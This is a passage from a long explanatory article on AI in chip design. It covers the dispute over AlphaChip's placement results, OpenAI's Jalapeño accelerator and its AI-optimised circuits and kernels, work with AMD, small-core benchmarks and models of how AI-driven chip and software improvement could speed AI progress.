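Pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires on BlackParrot by 22% compared with training from scratch, and without it training failed altogether on MemPool Group. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that the 2023 test had understated the method. But even with pre-training, simulated annealing still had shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases (the three designs on three manufacturing processes) and a better score on AlphaChip's formula in six. AlphaChip had fewer total missed deadlines in just over half the cases.

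The second objection was that the 2023 test used too little compute. It ran 26 programs to generate practice layouts, compared with 512 in the original work, and used 8 GPUs instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues also said that the team had stopped training too early. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues used 256 of these programs and trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested. They kept 8 GPUs, citing a later Google paper that recommended a setup of that size. On the version of Ariane that Google had released, their runs scored better than the results Google had published with the code, so too little training probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's losses on that design. Their setup still differed from the one in *Nature*. Even with this smaller setup, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, counting one GPU as ten CPUs, compared with 896 for simulated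 annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's program.

A dispute over starting positions ended more in Google's favour. Google's code groups the gates using rough positions for all the components, which commercial software has calculated. The *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned this step. In 2023 the San Diego team found that good starting positions shortened AlphaChip's wires by 7 to 10%, and Markov argued that AlphaChip owed part of its success to the commercial software. Goldie and colleagues answered that the network isn't given these positions. They said the San Diego test had put every component in the same spot, which produced useless groups. When Goldie's team skipped the step on a TPU block, the result barely changed. In 2025 the San Diego team also found that AlphaChip did about as well without the starting positions on Ariane at 7 nanometres. The original paper should have described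 the step, but AlphaChip doesn't seem to depend on it.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that the manufacturing processes used in the tests were too old. Wires become congested differently below 10 nanometres, and they had developed AlphaChip for 7 nanometres and smaller. The 2025 study therefore added two kinds of 7-nanometre test. The first used the academic process from the table above. The second used the version of Ariane that Google had released, on which simulated annealing's estimated wire length was 14% shorter than AlphaChip's. The team also joined four copies of that design into one with 532 macros, because Google had said that AlphaChip worked in production on blocks with more than 500. AlphaChip finished this larger design only with pre-training, after 189 hours, while simulated annealing's wires were 12% shorter after 10 hours. The larger design is artificial, and the files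 for Google's Ariane had no timing information, so the tests on these two designs cover only wire length and AlphaChip's own score.

Proprietary data is the hardest problem to resolve. Google hasn't released the TPU blocks or the data for pre-training. Goldie and colleagues say that anyone can inspect the reinforcement-learning code and that a second Google team reproduced the results before the release, but outsiders can't repeat that check without the blocks. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and didn't receive any. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the critics more than ten times for the exact netlists behind the 2023 results and didn't get them. Cheng and colleagues have since published their test cases and scripts, apart from the confidential 12-nanometre data. They acknowledge that nobody can exactly recreate the 2023 inputs,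 because the program that grouped the gates gives different results each time.

### What *Nature* decided

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper, warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. After a second round of peer review, it removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the original team. Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting.

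Markov disagreed in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), writing that the addendum mostly repeated earlier arguments and added results for only one more private block. He also objected that Google had released the pre-trained network without its training data, so nobody could rule out that it had been trained on the designs used to test it. Such training would have helped AlphaChip in the San Diego tests, but it lost most of them.

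*Nature*'s editors found no reason to correct or retract the paper. Their decision doesn't show which program an engineer should use, because the addendum includes no comparison of AlphaChip with the best alternatives on public designs.

### What is still unknown

Public evidence shows fairly clearly that the downloadable version of AlphaChip produces usable layouts, but that commercial software usually produces shorter wires on public designs with a tiny fraction of the computation. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the original claims.

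It is less clear how well AlphaChip performed on Google's own chips, where it easily beat commercial programs in the blind study. Goldie and colleagues suggest that the critics got different results because they compared AlphaChip with software released years later. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues also tried Cadence's 2019 version on Ariane at 7 nanometres, and its wires were still 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. AlphaChip may work better on Google's blocks, because new TPU blocks probably resemble the older ones it was trained on and Google's engineers could adjust its settings for them. Google may also have tested different commercial programs, or used them differently.

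Markov suggests that Google used inferior layouts in unimportant parts of its chips to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project. They say the chip team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts. The growing number of AlphaChip layouts gives their argument some support, because engineers would probably have stopped using a tool that made their chips worse. But it doesn't show that simulated annealing or a commercial program would have done worse on the same blocks.

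AlphaChip's formula correlates only weakly with the final measurements of a chip, which is a deeper problem because it affects every method that optimises the formula. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 layouts of Ariane by the formula and by each final measurement. On a scale from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for complete agreement, the correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for both measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in 2023 that weak correlations are common in machine learning, and that the team had looked only at layouts with good scores. Excluding layouts with poor scores does tend to weaken a correlation, but engineers have to choose among the good ones, where a better score barely helps to predict whether the chip will meet its timing deadlines.

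### Placement in 2026

Researchers have since changed most parts of the original method. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026), whose own method uses evolutionary search, lists several successors. ChiPFormer learns from existing layouts before it places anything, so it needs less practice. EfficientPlace adds a tree search, and MaskRegulate improves a finished layout rather than starting from an empty chip. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts, because a fixed formula leaves out much of what experts consider, such as power delivery.

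It is hard to say how much better these systems are. Cheng and colleagues criticise most papers on reinforcement learning for placement for using old contest circuits and not measuring the chip after routing. A 2024 benchmark from China did make these measurements, on 20 circuits, seven of which had macros. Markov reports that the machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and two related optimisation programs. The benchmark could not include AlphaChip. Newer work aims more directly at improving the final measurements. *PPAPlace* (2026), for example, builds objectives from several design stages into the placement step.

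The evidence on industrial use is older. In 2024, Google DeepMind said that the chip company MediaTek had extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips and that new versions were in development. Goldie and colleagues also say AlphaChip inspired work including AI products from Synopsys and Cadence, but those products may not place macros the same way. Google's published counts of layouts stop at Trillium and Axion, so they don't show how much of its newest TPUs AlphaChip arranged. Goldie and Mirhoseini have moved on to Ricursive Intelligence, which they founded to design chips with AI.

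## AI accelerators designed with language models

AlphaChip arranges components that engineers have already designed. Since 2025, developers have also used language models to rewrite the circuits inside those components and to program the finished chip. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained language models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others because Jalapeño wasn't designed for training new models.

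### Who designed Jalapeño

People set the goal and the architecture. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Lorica (2026) in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* that the project began with a decision by the company's leaders to lower the cost of running models.

His team chose an architecture that moves data as little as possible. According to ServeTheHome, each group of cores has its own slice of the main memory beside it. A fast, specialised network carries the types of exchange between cores that language models use most often, and a general network carries the rest. On a GPU, memory requests pass through a larger shared system, which adds delay.

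The engineers also chose to have Jalapeño both read prompts and write answers, rather than use a separate chip for each task. It switches off whichever units a task doesn't need. Separate chips can each suit one task, but the operator then has to predict how many of each it will need, and the cached context of every conversation has to move between them.

OpenAI used its models mainly on the logic. The models proposed changes to the arithmetic circuits, and OpenAI says they also helped engineers explore alternative implementations and measure and verify each one faster.

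Broadcom then did most of the work of turning the logic into a chip. OpenAI credits it with the "silicon implementation", which includes the physical design, and with the networking hardware. The manufacturer Celestica contributed the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom.

### XLS

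The models used XLS, an open-source tool for high-level synthesis, which automatically translates ordinary-looking program code into RTL. An engineer or a model writes a function that describes what a circuit should calculate. XLS then assigns each operation to a clock cycle, inserts registers to hold intermediate results, and generates the Verilog.

If a designer asks for a multiplier that takes two clock cycles, XLS splits the calculation into two parts and puts registers between them. If the designer asks for one cycle, XLS leaves out those registers, which saves area, but the whole calculation then has to finish within that cycle. The designer can switch between the two versions by changing a setting, whereas in hand-written Verilog an engineer would have to move the registers and rewrite the surrounding code.

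Language models are well suited to designing hardware in code that resembles software, because their training data contains far more software than Verilog. The code can also run as software, so testing the arithmetic takes much less time than simulating the finished circuit. Layout tools are still needed to check whether a version is small and fast enough, but fewer bad candidates reach that stage.

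ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Chip teams usually avoid this, because each late change can force them to redo verification. OpenAI's team was evidently confident that it could check new versions quickly.

### Nine, 16 or 20 months

OpenAI's most widely repeated claim is that the chip took nine months, but Lorica had also heard 16 and 19 months. The figures are compatible because they measure periods with different start and end points.

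In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the first hiring to mid-2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. The nine months run from the first RTL to tape-out, so the team must have started writing RTL around February 2025. The first chip came back from the factory under 20 months after the architecture concept, which dates from late 2024.

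| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| First RTL to tape-out | About 9 months |
| First hiring to tape-out | About 16 months |
| Concept to first chip | Under 20 months |

Accounts differ on when the chip first worked. According to ServeTheHome's summary of OpenAI's timeline, Codex was running on it in early 2026. But Shan and colleagues report only three months of work on actual silicon by late August, which suggests that it first worked in May.

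OpenAI also wrote in its June announcement that the chip went "from design to production in nine months", which is misleading if "production" means volume manufacturing. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come towards the end of 2027. A revised version, called B0, was still in the factory in August.

Jalapeño still took only about a year from concept to tape-out, and Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* treats 18 to 24 months as quick. It is much harder to say how much of the difference came from AI, because nobody has built a comparable chip with the same people and budget but without language models. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a great deal of money, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom also brought long experience of physical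 design, and GPT-4o, the model OpenAI used at the start, was far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Smaller arithmetic circuits

The circuit savings are easier to attribute, because OpenAI could compare the designs before and after a change. According to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site that summarised OpenAI's technical report of November 2026, the models changed adders, multipliers, number conversions and the division of work between clock cycles in the vector unit, which handles operations such as softmax. In the matrix unit, they redesigned the circuits that multiply low-precision numbers and add up the products.

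One change was a new multiplier that took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Another was a new adder that was also about 15% smaller but still took two cycles.

Some of these savings are possible because of how floating-point addition works. To add two numbers, a circuit shifts one of them so that their digits line up, adds them, shifts the result back into standard form and rounds it. A circuit that adds up 32 products can repeat all these steps for every addition, or it can line up all the products with the largest one, add them as whole numbers and round once at the end. The second method usually needs fewer gates, but its result may differ from the first's in the last digit, so engineers have to decide which differences are acceptable before a program can check the circuit.

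OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of the standard cells (ready-made gates from the factory's catalogue) by about 13% across the whole vector unit and by 10% for the matrix unit.

In August, OpenAI had given Shan and colleagues the same 10% saving for the matrix unit but only 8% for the vector unit. It may have measured gate area in one case and the area of the whole unit in the other. A vector unit also contains memory for its working data, which doesn't shrink with the gates. If gates make up about 60% of the unit, a 13% saving in gate area is an 8% saving overall. A matrix unit consists almost entirely of arithmetic, so the two measures would nearly agree there. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both pairs of numbers.

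ServeTheHome's notes from OpenAI's August talk also list a 56% improvement to a 16-bit multiplier, but do not specify the metric. It may be a combined measure such as area multiplied by delay, which would improve by about 57% if the multiplier were 15% smaller and took half as many cycles.

These savings are stronger evidence than AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit, which Google's synthesis tools also found independently. The two area figures for OpenAI's multiplier and adder were taken after synthesis, so the models' versions were still smaller once the tools had done their own optimisation.

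According to 凤凰网, OpenAI confirmed the improvements while testing the manufactured chip. Such tests can show that the new circuits calculate correctly at the intended clock speed. They can't measure the saving directly because nobody manufactured the older version, so that comparison still depends on the design tools.

### Why a smaller circuit doesn't make an equally faster chip

OpenAI hasn't published the real shares, but suppose the matrix units fill 30% of a chip and the vector units 10%. Shrinking the matrix units by 10% and the vector units by 13% would free 3% and 1.3% of the chip, or 4.3% in total. This doesn't make the chip faster unless designers use the freed space.

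OpenAI says it used the savings to fit in more computing power. If a matrix multiplier takes 10% less area, the same space holds about 11% more of them (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). An operation that keeps all the multipliers busy, such as reading a long prompt, could run up to 11% faster, provided the memory, wiring and power supply can support the extra multipliers.

Generating text for a single user wouldn't speed up at all. The chip is then waiting for memory, and more multipliers would only add to the idle ones. If 30% of a service's running time depended on arithmetic, Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of

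1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/1.11) ≈ 1.03

or about 3%. Area also isn't the same as power. A smaller circuit usually uses less energy for each operation, but much of a chip's energy goes on moving data, which these changes don't affect.

The circuit savings therefore explain only a small part of Jalapeño's performance. Most of it must come from the architecture, memory and software.

### Programming the chip

Good software for a new chip normally takes a long time to develop, and OpenAI's models seem to have made a larger difference here. Engineers write Jalapeño's kernels in Gluon, OpenAI's own language for accelerators, which gives the programmer more control over the hardware than Triton does. Some kernels run to about 3,000 lines. According to Shan and colleagues, engineers guided the early kernels closely, but later an internal version of Codex did much more of the work alone.

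According to ServeTheHome, the AI system starts from a kernel that gives correct results and then searches for a fast version, choosing where to store each piece of data, which core does each task and in what order. Automatic correctness tests and a tool that looks for common programming errors check the candidates. OpenAI also has a simulator whose predictions are within 5% of the chip's measured speed, so its engineers can test ideas before running them on hardware.

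In one example, an attention kernel improved from 0.31% to 88.94% of its roofline in about 40 hours. This is a speedup of about 287 times, but the starting kernel was only meant to work, so the final percentage is more informative. The kernel can become at most 1.12 times faster without reducing its computation or memory traffic.

The AI-written versions of selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. OpenAI tested them on the chip itself and notes that the speedups don't apply to the whole model. If the improved blocks took half the model's running time and became 1.65 times as fast, the model would run about 1.25 times as fast. The human-written versions were also relatively new. Jalapeño's programmers had had the hardware for only a few months, whereas specialists have been refining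 attention kernels for Nvidia's chips since 2022.

OpenAI reports that Codex, using a model it calls GPT-Astra, helped the team get three open-weight models running fast within two months. None were in the original plan for the chip. One was DeepSeek R1, which uses DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, for which OpenAI had no kernel when benchmarking began. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote one without help from the company's kernel engineers. During the tests, throughput at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks. In eight days, the team went from splitting a model across eight chips to splitting it across 32.

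Confidence in AI's ability to program chips also seems to have influenced the hardware. Most accelerators have small, fast memories that software fills explicitly. Jalapeño's cores instead have a cache, as ordinary processors do, and can execute instructions out of order. This avoids some fixed delays, but the program has to request data early enough to arrive on time. OpenAI calls this design a clear and predictable target for programmers. Shan and colleagues think it is harder to reason about than the usual design, and that it works because Codex can do the tedious search for good timing. If they are right, AI has changed which architectures are practical, even though people chose this one.

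### Jalapeño against Blackwell

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. In the tests below, the systems generated one token at a time. Throughput counts tokens in both prompts and answers. Every cell gives Jalapeño's result first.

| Model (Nvidia system) | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Shortest time for a request, seconds | Fastest writing speed for one user, tokens per second |
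|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 | 694 and 182 |

Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per unit of power and produced responses 1.7 to 3.6 times as quickly. In chip design, improving one of these often worsens the other.

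The first column shows throughput per watt, based on the chips' power ratings of 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying each figure by the chip's rating gives throughput per chip, on which Jalapeño is 11% ahead on GPT-OSS but 17% behind on DeepSeek R1 and 23% behind on Kimi K2.5. Its advantage at peak throughput comes from using less electricity rather than doing more work per chip. OpenAI argues that power is the right basis for comparison, and Shan and colleagues agree that the company is shorter of electricity for its data centres than of money or floor space.

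A chip's power rating excludes the rest of the machine. According to Shan and colleagues, 128 Jalapeño chips and the processors and switches that serve them need about 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. That is slightly less than twice the chip's rating.

OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers 54 to 104 times the Nvidia system's throughput per kilowatt, but only when both generate text at the Nvidia system's top speed. To reach that speed, the Nvidia system has to serve very few users at once, which sharply reduces its throughput, while Jalapeño can still serve many. The comparison is therefore relevant only to customers who need that speed.

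The gains in speed come mostly from cutting delays. At 700 tokens per second, DeepSeek R1 takes 1.43 milliseconds per token, or about 23 microseconds for each of its 61 layers. In that time the chips have to read the weights, do the arithmetic and exchange results, so waiting even a few microseconds for another core takes up a large share of it. On the GB300 the same calculation gives about 97 microseconds per layer. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, 128 Jalapeño chips could generate 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for a user, but OpenAI acknowledges that the real system falls well short of this.

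Nvidia's systems perform better with multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module guesses several tokens and the main model checks them together. ServeTheHome reports that on DeepSeek R1 the technique reduced the lead of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which was still generating one token at a time, from 1.7 to 1.5 times in throughput per kilowatt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in response time. OpenAI expects multi-token prediction to make Jalapeño three to five times faster at the same efficiency, but hasn't demonstrated this on the benchmark.

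### Why Rubin is the fairer rival

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". A new custom chip ought to beat an older general-purpose one. Jalapeño uses HBM4, a newer kind of memory with higher bandwidth, as does Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Rubin taped out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and by August 2026 Nvidia was starting to ship it to customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

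They therefore compared OpenAI's results with figures that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July, in which Rubin had 5.4 times the throughput per megawatt of early GB200 systems. Jalapeño was still ahead per megawatt, even though it generated one token at a time and Rubin used multi-token prediction. The two were about level per dollar. The cost comparison partly reflects prices rather than engineering, because OpenAI pays Broadcom a smaller profit margin than Nvidia charges.

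On paper, Jalapeño's arithmetic isn't much more efficient than Rubin's. The B0 version performs 13.4 petaflops on 4-bit numbers at 700 watts, or about 19 petaflops per kilowatt. One Rubin compute die performs 17.5 petaflops at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 per kilowatt. This is more evidence that Jalapeño's advantage doesn't come mainly from its arithmetic circuits, where the language models made most of their hardware changes.

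OpenAI supplied the benchmark figures. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models' scores on a set of maths problems matched those on Nvidia's chips, so the speed didn't come from less accurate arithmetic. But they hadn't seen results on AgentX, their benchmark of long conversations with many turns, which strain the cached context and the software that manages it far more than a single prompt and answer do. The three models were also older and simpler to run than the newest ones that Nvidia and AMD had tested.

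Both chips were at an early stage, and either ranking could change as their software improves. OpenAI's results came from the first version of Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues put B0's gain in performance per watt at about 25%.

### OpenAI's models on AMD's circuits

Jalapeño does not show whether the models can improve circuits that an established chip company has already optimised. OpenAI addressed this question in November 2026 in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which also covers work with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs.

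The models rewrote the SystemVerilog for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. According to 凤凰网, they used design tools from Synopsys to check that each new version behaved like the original and to estimate its power, performance and area (PPA). The best result was a 14% improvement in PPA. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year.

AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into its production design files for later versions. It also checked changes to blocks of its next flagship CPU, and the gains were less than 10%.

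AMD's decision to use the changes is stronger evidence than the percentage, because a mistake in a manufactured chip is so expensive to fix. AMD's engineers also had no need to prove that OpenAI's method works on their chip, although the two companies have close commercial ties. AMD says OpenAI expects to start using AMD's new Helios systems in the second half of 2026, as the first phase of an agreement to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. OpenAI's advice on where models are heading has also influenced the design of AMD's MI400 generation.

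The 14% is hard to interpret by itself because PPA covers power, performance and area, and a circuit that uses 14% less power is a different achievement from one that is 14% smaller. It is also the best result, not the average. 凤凰网 cautions that gains in particular blocks don't translate into equal gains for a whole GPU or CPU. If the improved block used 5% of the GPU's power and the whole gain were in power, the GPU would use 0.7% less power. Dozens of such improvements could add up to a substantial gain.

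### Tests on small processors

OpenAI also tested several generations of its models on two small processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are open-source designs for RISC-V, a free standard that defines the instructions a processor can execute. Commercial circuits are secret, so outsiders can make comparisons more easily with public cores.

In one task, the model received the existing RTL and had to increase the core's throughput. In the other, it had to produce a core from only a written specification. The study scored 9,881 runs across five models and various limits on token use.

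GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score at improving both cores, using about 112,000 tokens per run. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same family. PicoRV32's designer aimed for a small circuit rather than a fast one, so there was probably a lot of speed to gain.

All five models did better when they designed a core from the specification than when they improved an existing one. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on OpenAI's normalised scale for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex. Scores were higher partly because the models could choose a faster structure from the start. OpenAI notes that the specification also allowed them to omit performance counters and some extra instructions, so a higher score doesn't make the new cores better products.

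The test also had no strict limit on area and no timing check after physical synthesis, when software estimates the delays in real gates and wires. A processor's speed is the number of instructions it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Suppose a core completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 500 MHz, or 250 million per second. If a redesign raises this to 0.8 per cycle but its longer chains of logic limit the clock to 300 MHz, the core completes 240 million instructions per second. It is slightly slower, although it does 60% more in each cycle. OpenAI plans to add stricter requirements, area limits and timing checks.

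These cores are tiny compared with an AI accelerator, and engineers have published many similar designs that the models may have seen in training. The tests are therefore better for comparing models than for judging whether a model could by itself design a chip like Jalapeño. As a next step, OpenAI is working with Synopsys to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use chip-design software the way a specialist does.

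### Redwood

The start-up Architect Labs has given AI more of the design work. Its accelerator, Redwood, took two architects less than two weeks, and Chinese press coverage describes it as designed entirely by AI. Redwood is running on an FPGA.

Redwood's two weeks and Jalapeño's nine months cover different work. Jalapeño's nine months include physical design for one of the most advanced manufacturing processes, and the result had to be safe to manufacture in large numbers. On an FPGA, the wires and logic cells already exist, and the design only configures them. A mistake takes a few hours to fix, so a team can do far less verification before trying a design.

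A working FPGA shows that the logic performs real calculations, which is better evidence than a simulation. It doesn't show how fast the design would run as a manufactured chip or how much power it would use. Architect Labs' figures for manufactured silicon are projections and, like FAST's simulations, can miss problems with wiring, heat or timing that appear only in physical design.

Redwood is more interesting as a sign of how little work unusual designs could take. If two people can produce working logic in two weeks, a company could try an accelerator for a kind of model that nobody else builds for. It could run the design on an FPGA without manufacturing a chip, if it could tolerate the lower clock speed.

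### Ripple-65B

Ricursive Intelligence, which AlphaChip's creators founded, began by training its own language model to power its chip-design software. It has released a general-purpose version, Ripple-65B Preview, whose weights anyone can download.

Engineers designed the model to suit Nvidia's hardware, much as the second section described. The model uses all 65 billion parameters to process every token, instead of dividing them among experts as DeepSeek does. This takes about 390 billion operations per token in training, compared with 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3, but it avoids heavy data traffic between GPUs. The model has 80 layers, each 5,120 wide, which is a multiple of 128.

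Training used 40% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate, with no custom kernels, no low-precision arithmetic and only simple ways of splitting the model. That is close to the 44% DeepSeek-V3 reached with much more elaborate engineering. The comparison is loose because the chips and number formats differed, but it suggests that choosing a simple model can replace a good deal of kernel work.

The choice makes generating text inefficient unless a chip serves many users at once, because the chip has to read all 65 billion weights for each token. Ricursive says Ripple runs efficiently on small local machines such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, which have plenty of arithmetic capacity but low memory bandwidth. Such a machine often serves one user, so by the roofline model its arithmetic units would be mostly idle while Ripple generates text. Ripple's advantage there is probably that it fits in memory, which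 larger mixture-of-experts models may not.

Ripple cost $32 million to develop, including failed experiments, and scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. Ricursive says this was the best result for an American open-weight model. Much of the saving came from changes to the model and its training rather than from hardware. The team tried these changes on small versions first and kept those that still helped at 4 billion parameters, dropping one that had looked good on the smallest versions but made no difference at that size. At 4 billion parameters, the combined changes matched the performance of Olmo 3, an earlier open model, on code with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

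With Ripple, people fitted a model to existing chips rather than using AI to design new ones. Ricursive says an internal variant of the model runs its chip-design platform, but it hasn't yet reported a circuit or chip that the platform produced.

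## What the evidence implies for the pace of AI progress

If an AI-written kernel makes training 10% faster, every later run on that chip benefits, but the gain comes only once. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement makes the next one larger or quicker. Researchers have modelled when this would happen. In late 2026, measurements of overall progress at Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave quite different results.

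### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

- **Software.** AI improves algorithms, data and code, so the same chips train and run better models. A new kernel can pay off within a day, and a new training method after the weeks or months of a training run.
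- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips. Each design then has to go through a factory and into data centres, which adds many months.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots make more chips, and also the factories and machines that produce them. This loop has the longest delay, because a chip factory takes years to build.

All three loops increase effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson and colleagues argue that the slower loops could keep progress accelerating even if software could not be improved further. They estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, but this estimate doesn't cover when the process will start.

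Most of the AI work described so far belongs to the software loop, while AlphaChip's layouts and Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits belong to the chip-technology loop. The production loop has barely begun. The closest example is Substrate's use of AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of chip printing.

### When software progress would feed on itself

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computation for the same result. If r is 1.2, a field that goes from 1,000 to 2,000 total researcher-years makes its software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient.

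While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does all of it, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. After one doubling of cumulative effort, research goes 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling takes twice as much work. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

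| r | Second doubling, months | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Progress continues but slows down when r is below 1, and accelerates when r is above 1. Above 1, the formula eventually gives an absurd result, such as infinitely efficient software in under eight years when r is 1.2. In reality, r must fall as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency, so the important question is how long r stays above 1.

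Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) gives about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) uses a best guess of 1.2 for the moment when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

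One objection is that researchers also need chips for experiments. The historical estimates come from periods when the supply of computing power was growing, so they may credit people with gains that extra chips made possible. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays fixed, doubling software efficiency makes research only √2 times as fast. The ratio in the formula becomes 2^(1 − r/2), so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If r is 1.2, each doubling of effort would take about a third longer than the last.

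The usual reply is that efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. A faster training kernel, for example, directly increases the number of experiments a laboratory can run. If the compute needed per experiment falls at the same rate as the cost of AI labour, the threshold goes back to 1. But this reply works only if small or fixed-size experiments are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas on models near the size of the largest ones, a useful experiment needs more compute as the models grow.

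*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses AI companies' spending to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. In its main model, the two are fairly good substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for experiments near the largest scale, labour can hardly replace compute at all. There isn't yet enough data to tell which model is right.

Another objection is that software might improve more slowly if the supply of chips stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations on small models and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gains that others had estimated. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

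For chip technology, the historical r was much higher. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that circuit density on chips grew by about 35% a year while the research effort behind it grew by about 7%, which implies an r of roughly 5. The chip-technology loop could therefore be powerful as well as slow, although chip makers have found it harder to shrink circuits since the period the paper covers.

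### How far a kernel can improve

The calculation with r assumes that another doubling is always possible, which isn't true for one kernel on one chip. The Jalapeño attention kernel improved by a little over eight doublings in about 40 hours, but it reached 88.94% of its roofline, so it can become at most 1.12 times faster, which is a sixth of another doubling.

The same limit applies to a whole training run. Training DeepSeek-V3 used about 44% of its chips' peak 16-bit speed, so perfect software would have made it at most 2.3 times as fast at that precision. Doing all the arithmetic in 8 bits would have raised that limit to about 4.5 times.

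These savings are large for whoever pays for the training, but they can also be compared with the usual pace of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). At that pace, a speedup of 2.3 times is equivalent to between nine and ten months of progress, and 4.5 times to about 17 months. The 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time equals about three and a half days of progress.

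Developers can raise the limit by changing the calculation, as FlashAttention and some agents' kernels for the Muon optimiser did. Lowering precision also raises it, but few halvings remain after going from 16 to 8 to 4 bits. Such improvements depend on new ideas about the model, so they count as part of the research that r describes.

Fast tuning also gets more computation out of each generation of chips. Suppose a company replaces its chips every two years, and its engineers need the first year to raise the software steadily from half speed to full speed. Over the two years, the chips deliver 87.5% of what they could. If agents do the same work in one month, the chips deliver about 99%, a gain of 13%. The company gets this gain with each generation, but the gains don't compound, because each new chip starts with untuned software.

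### How much a shorter design cycle helps

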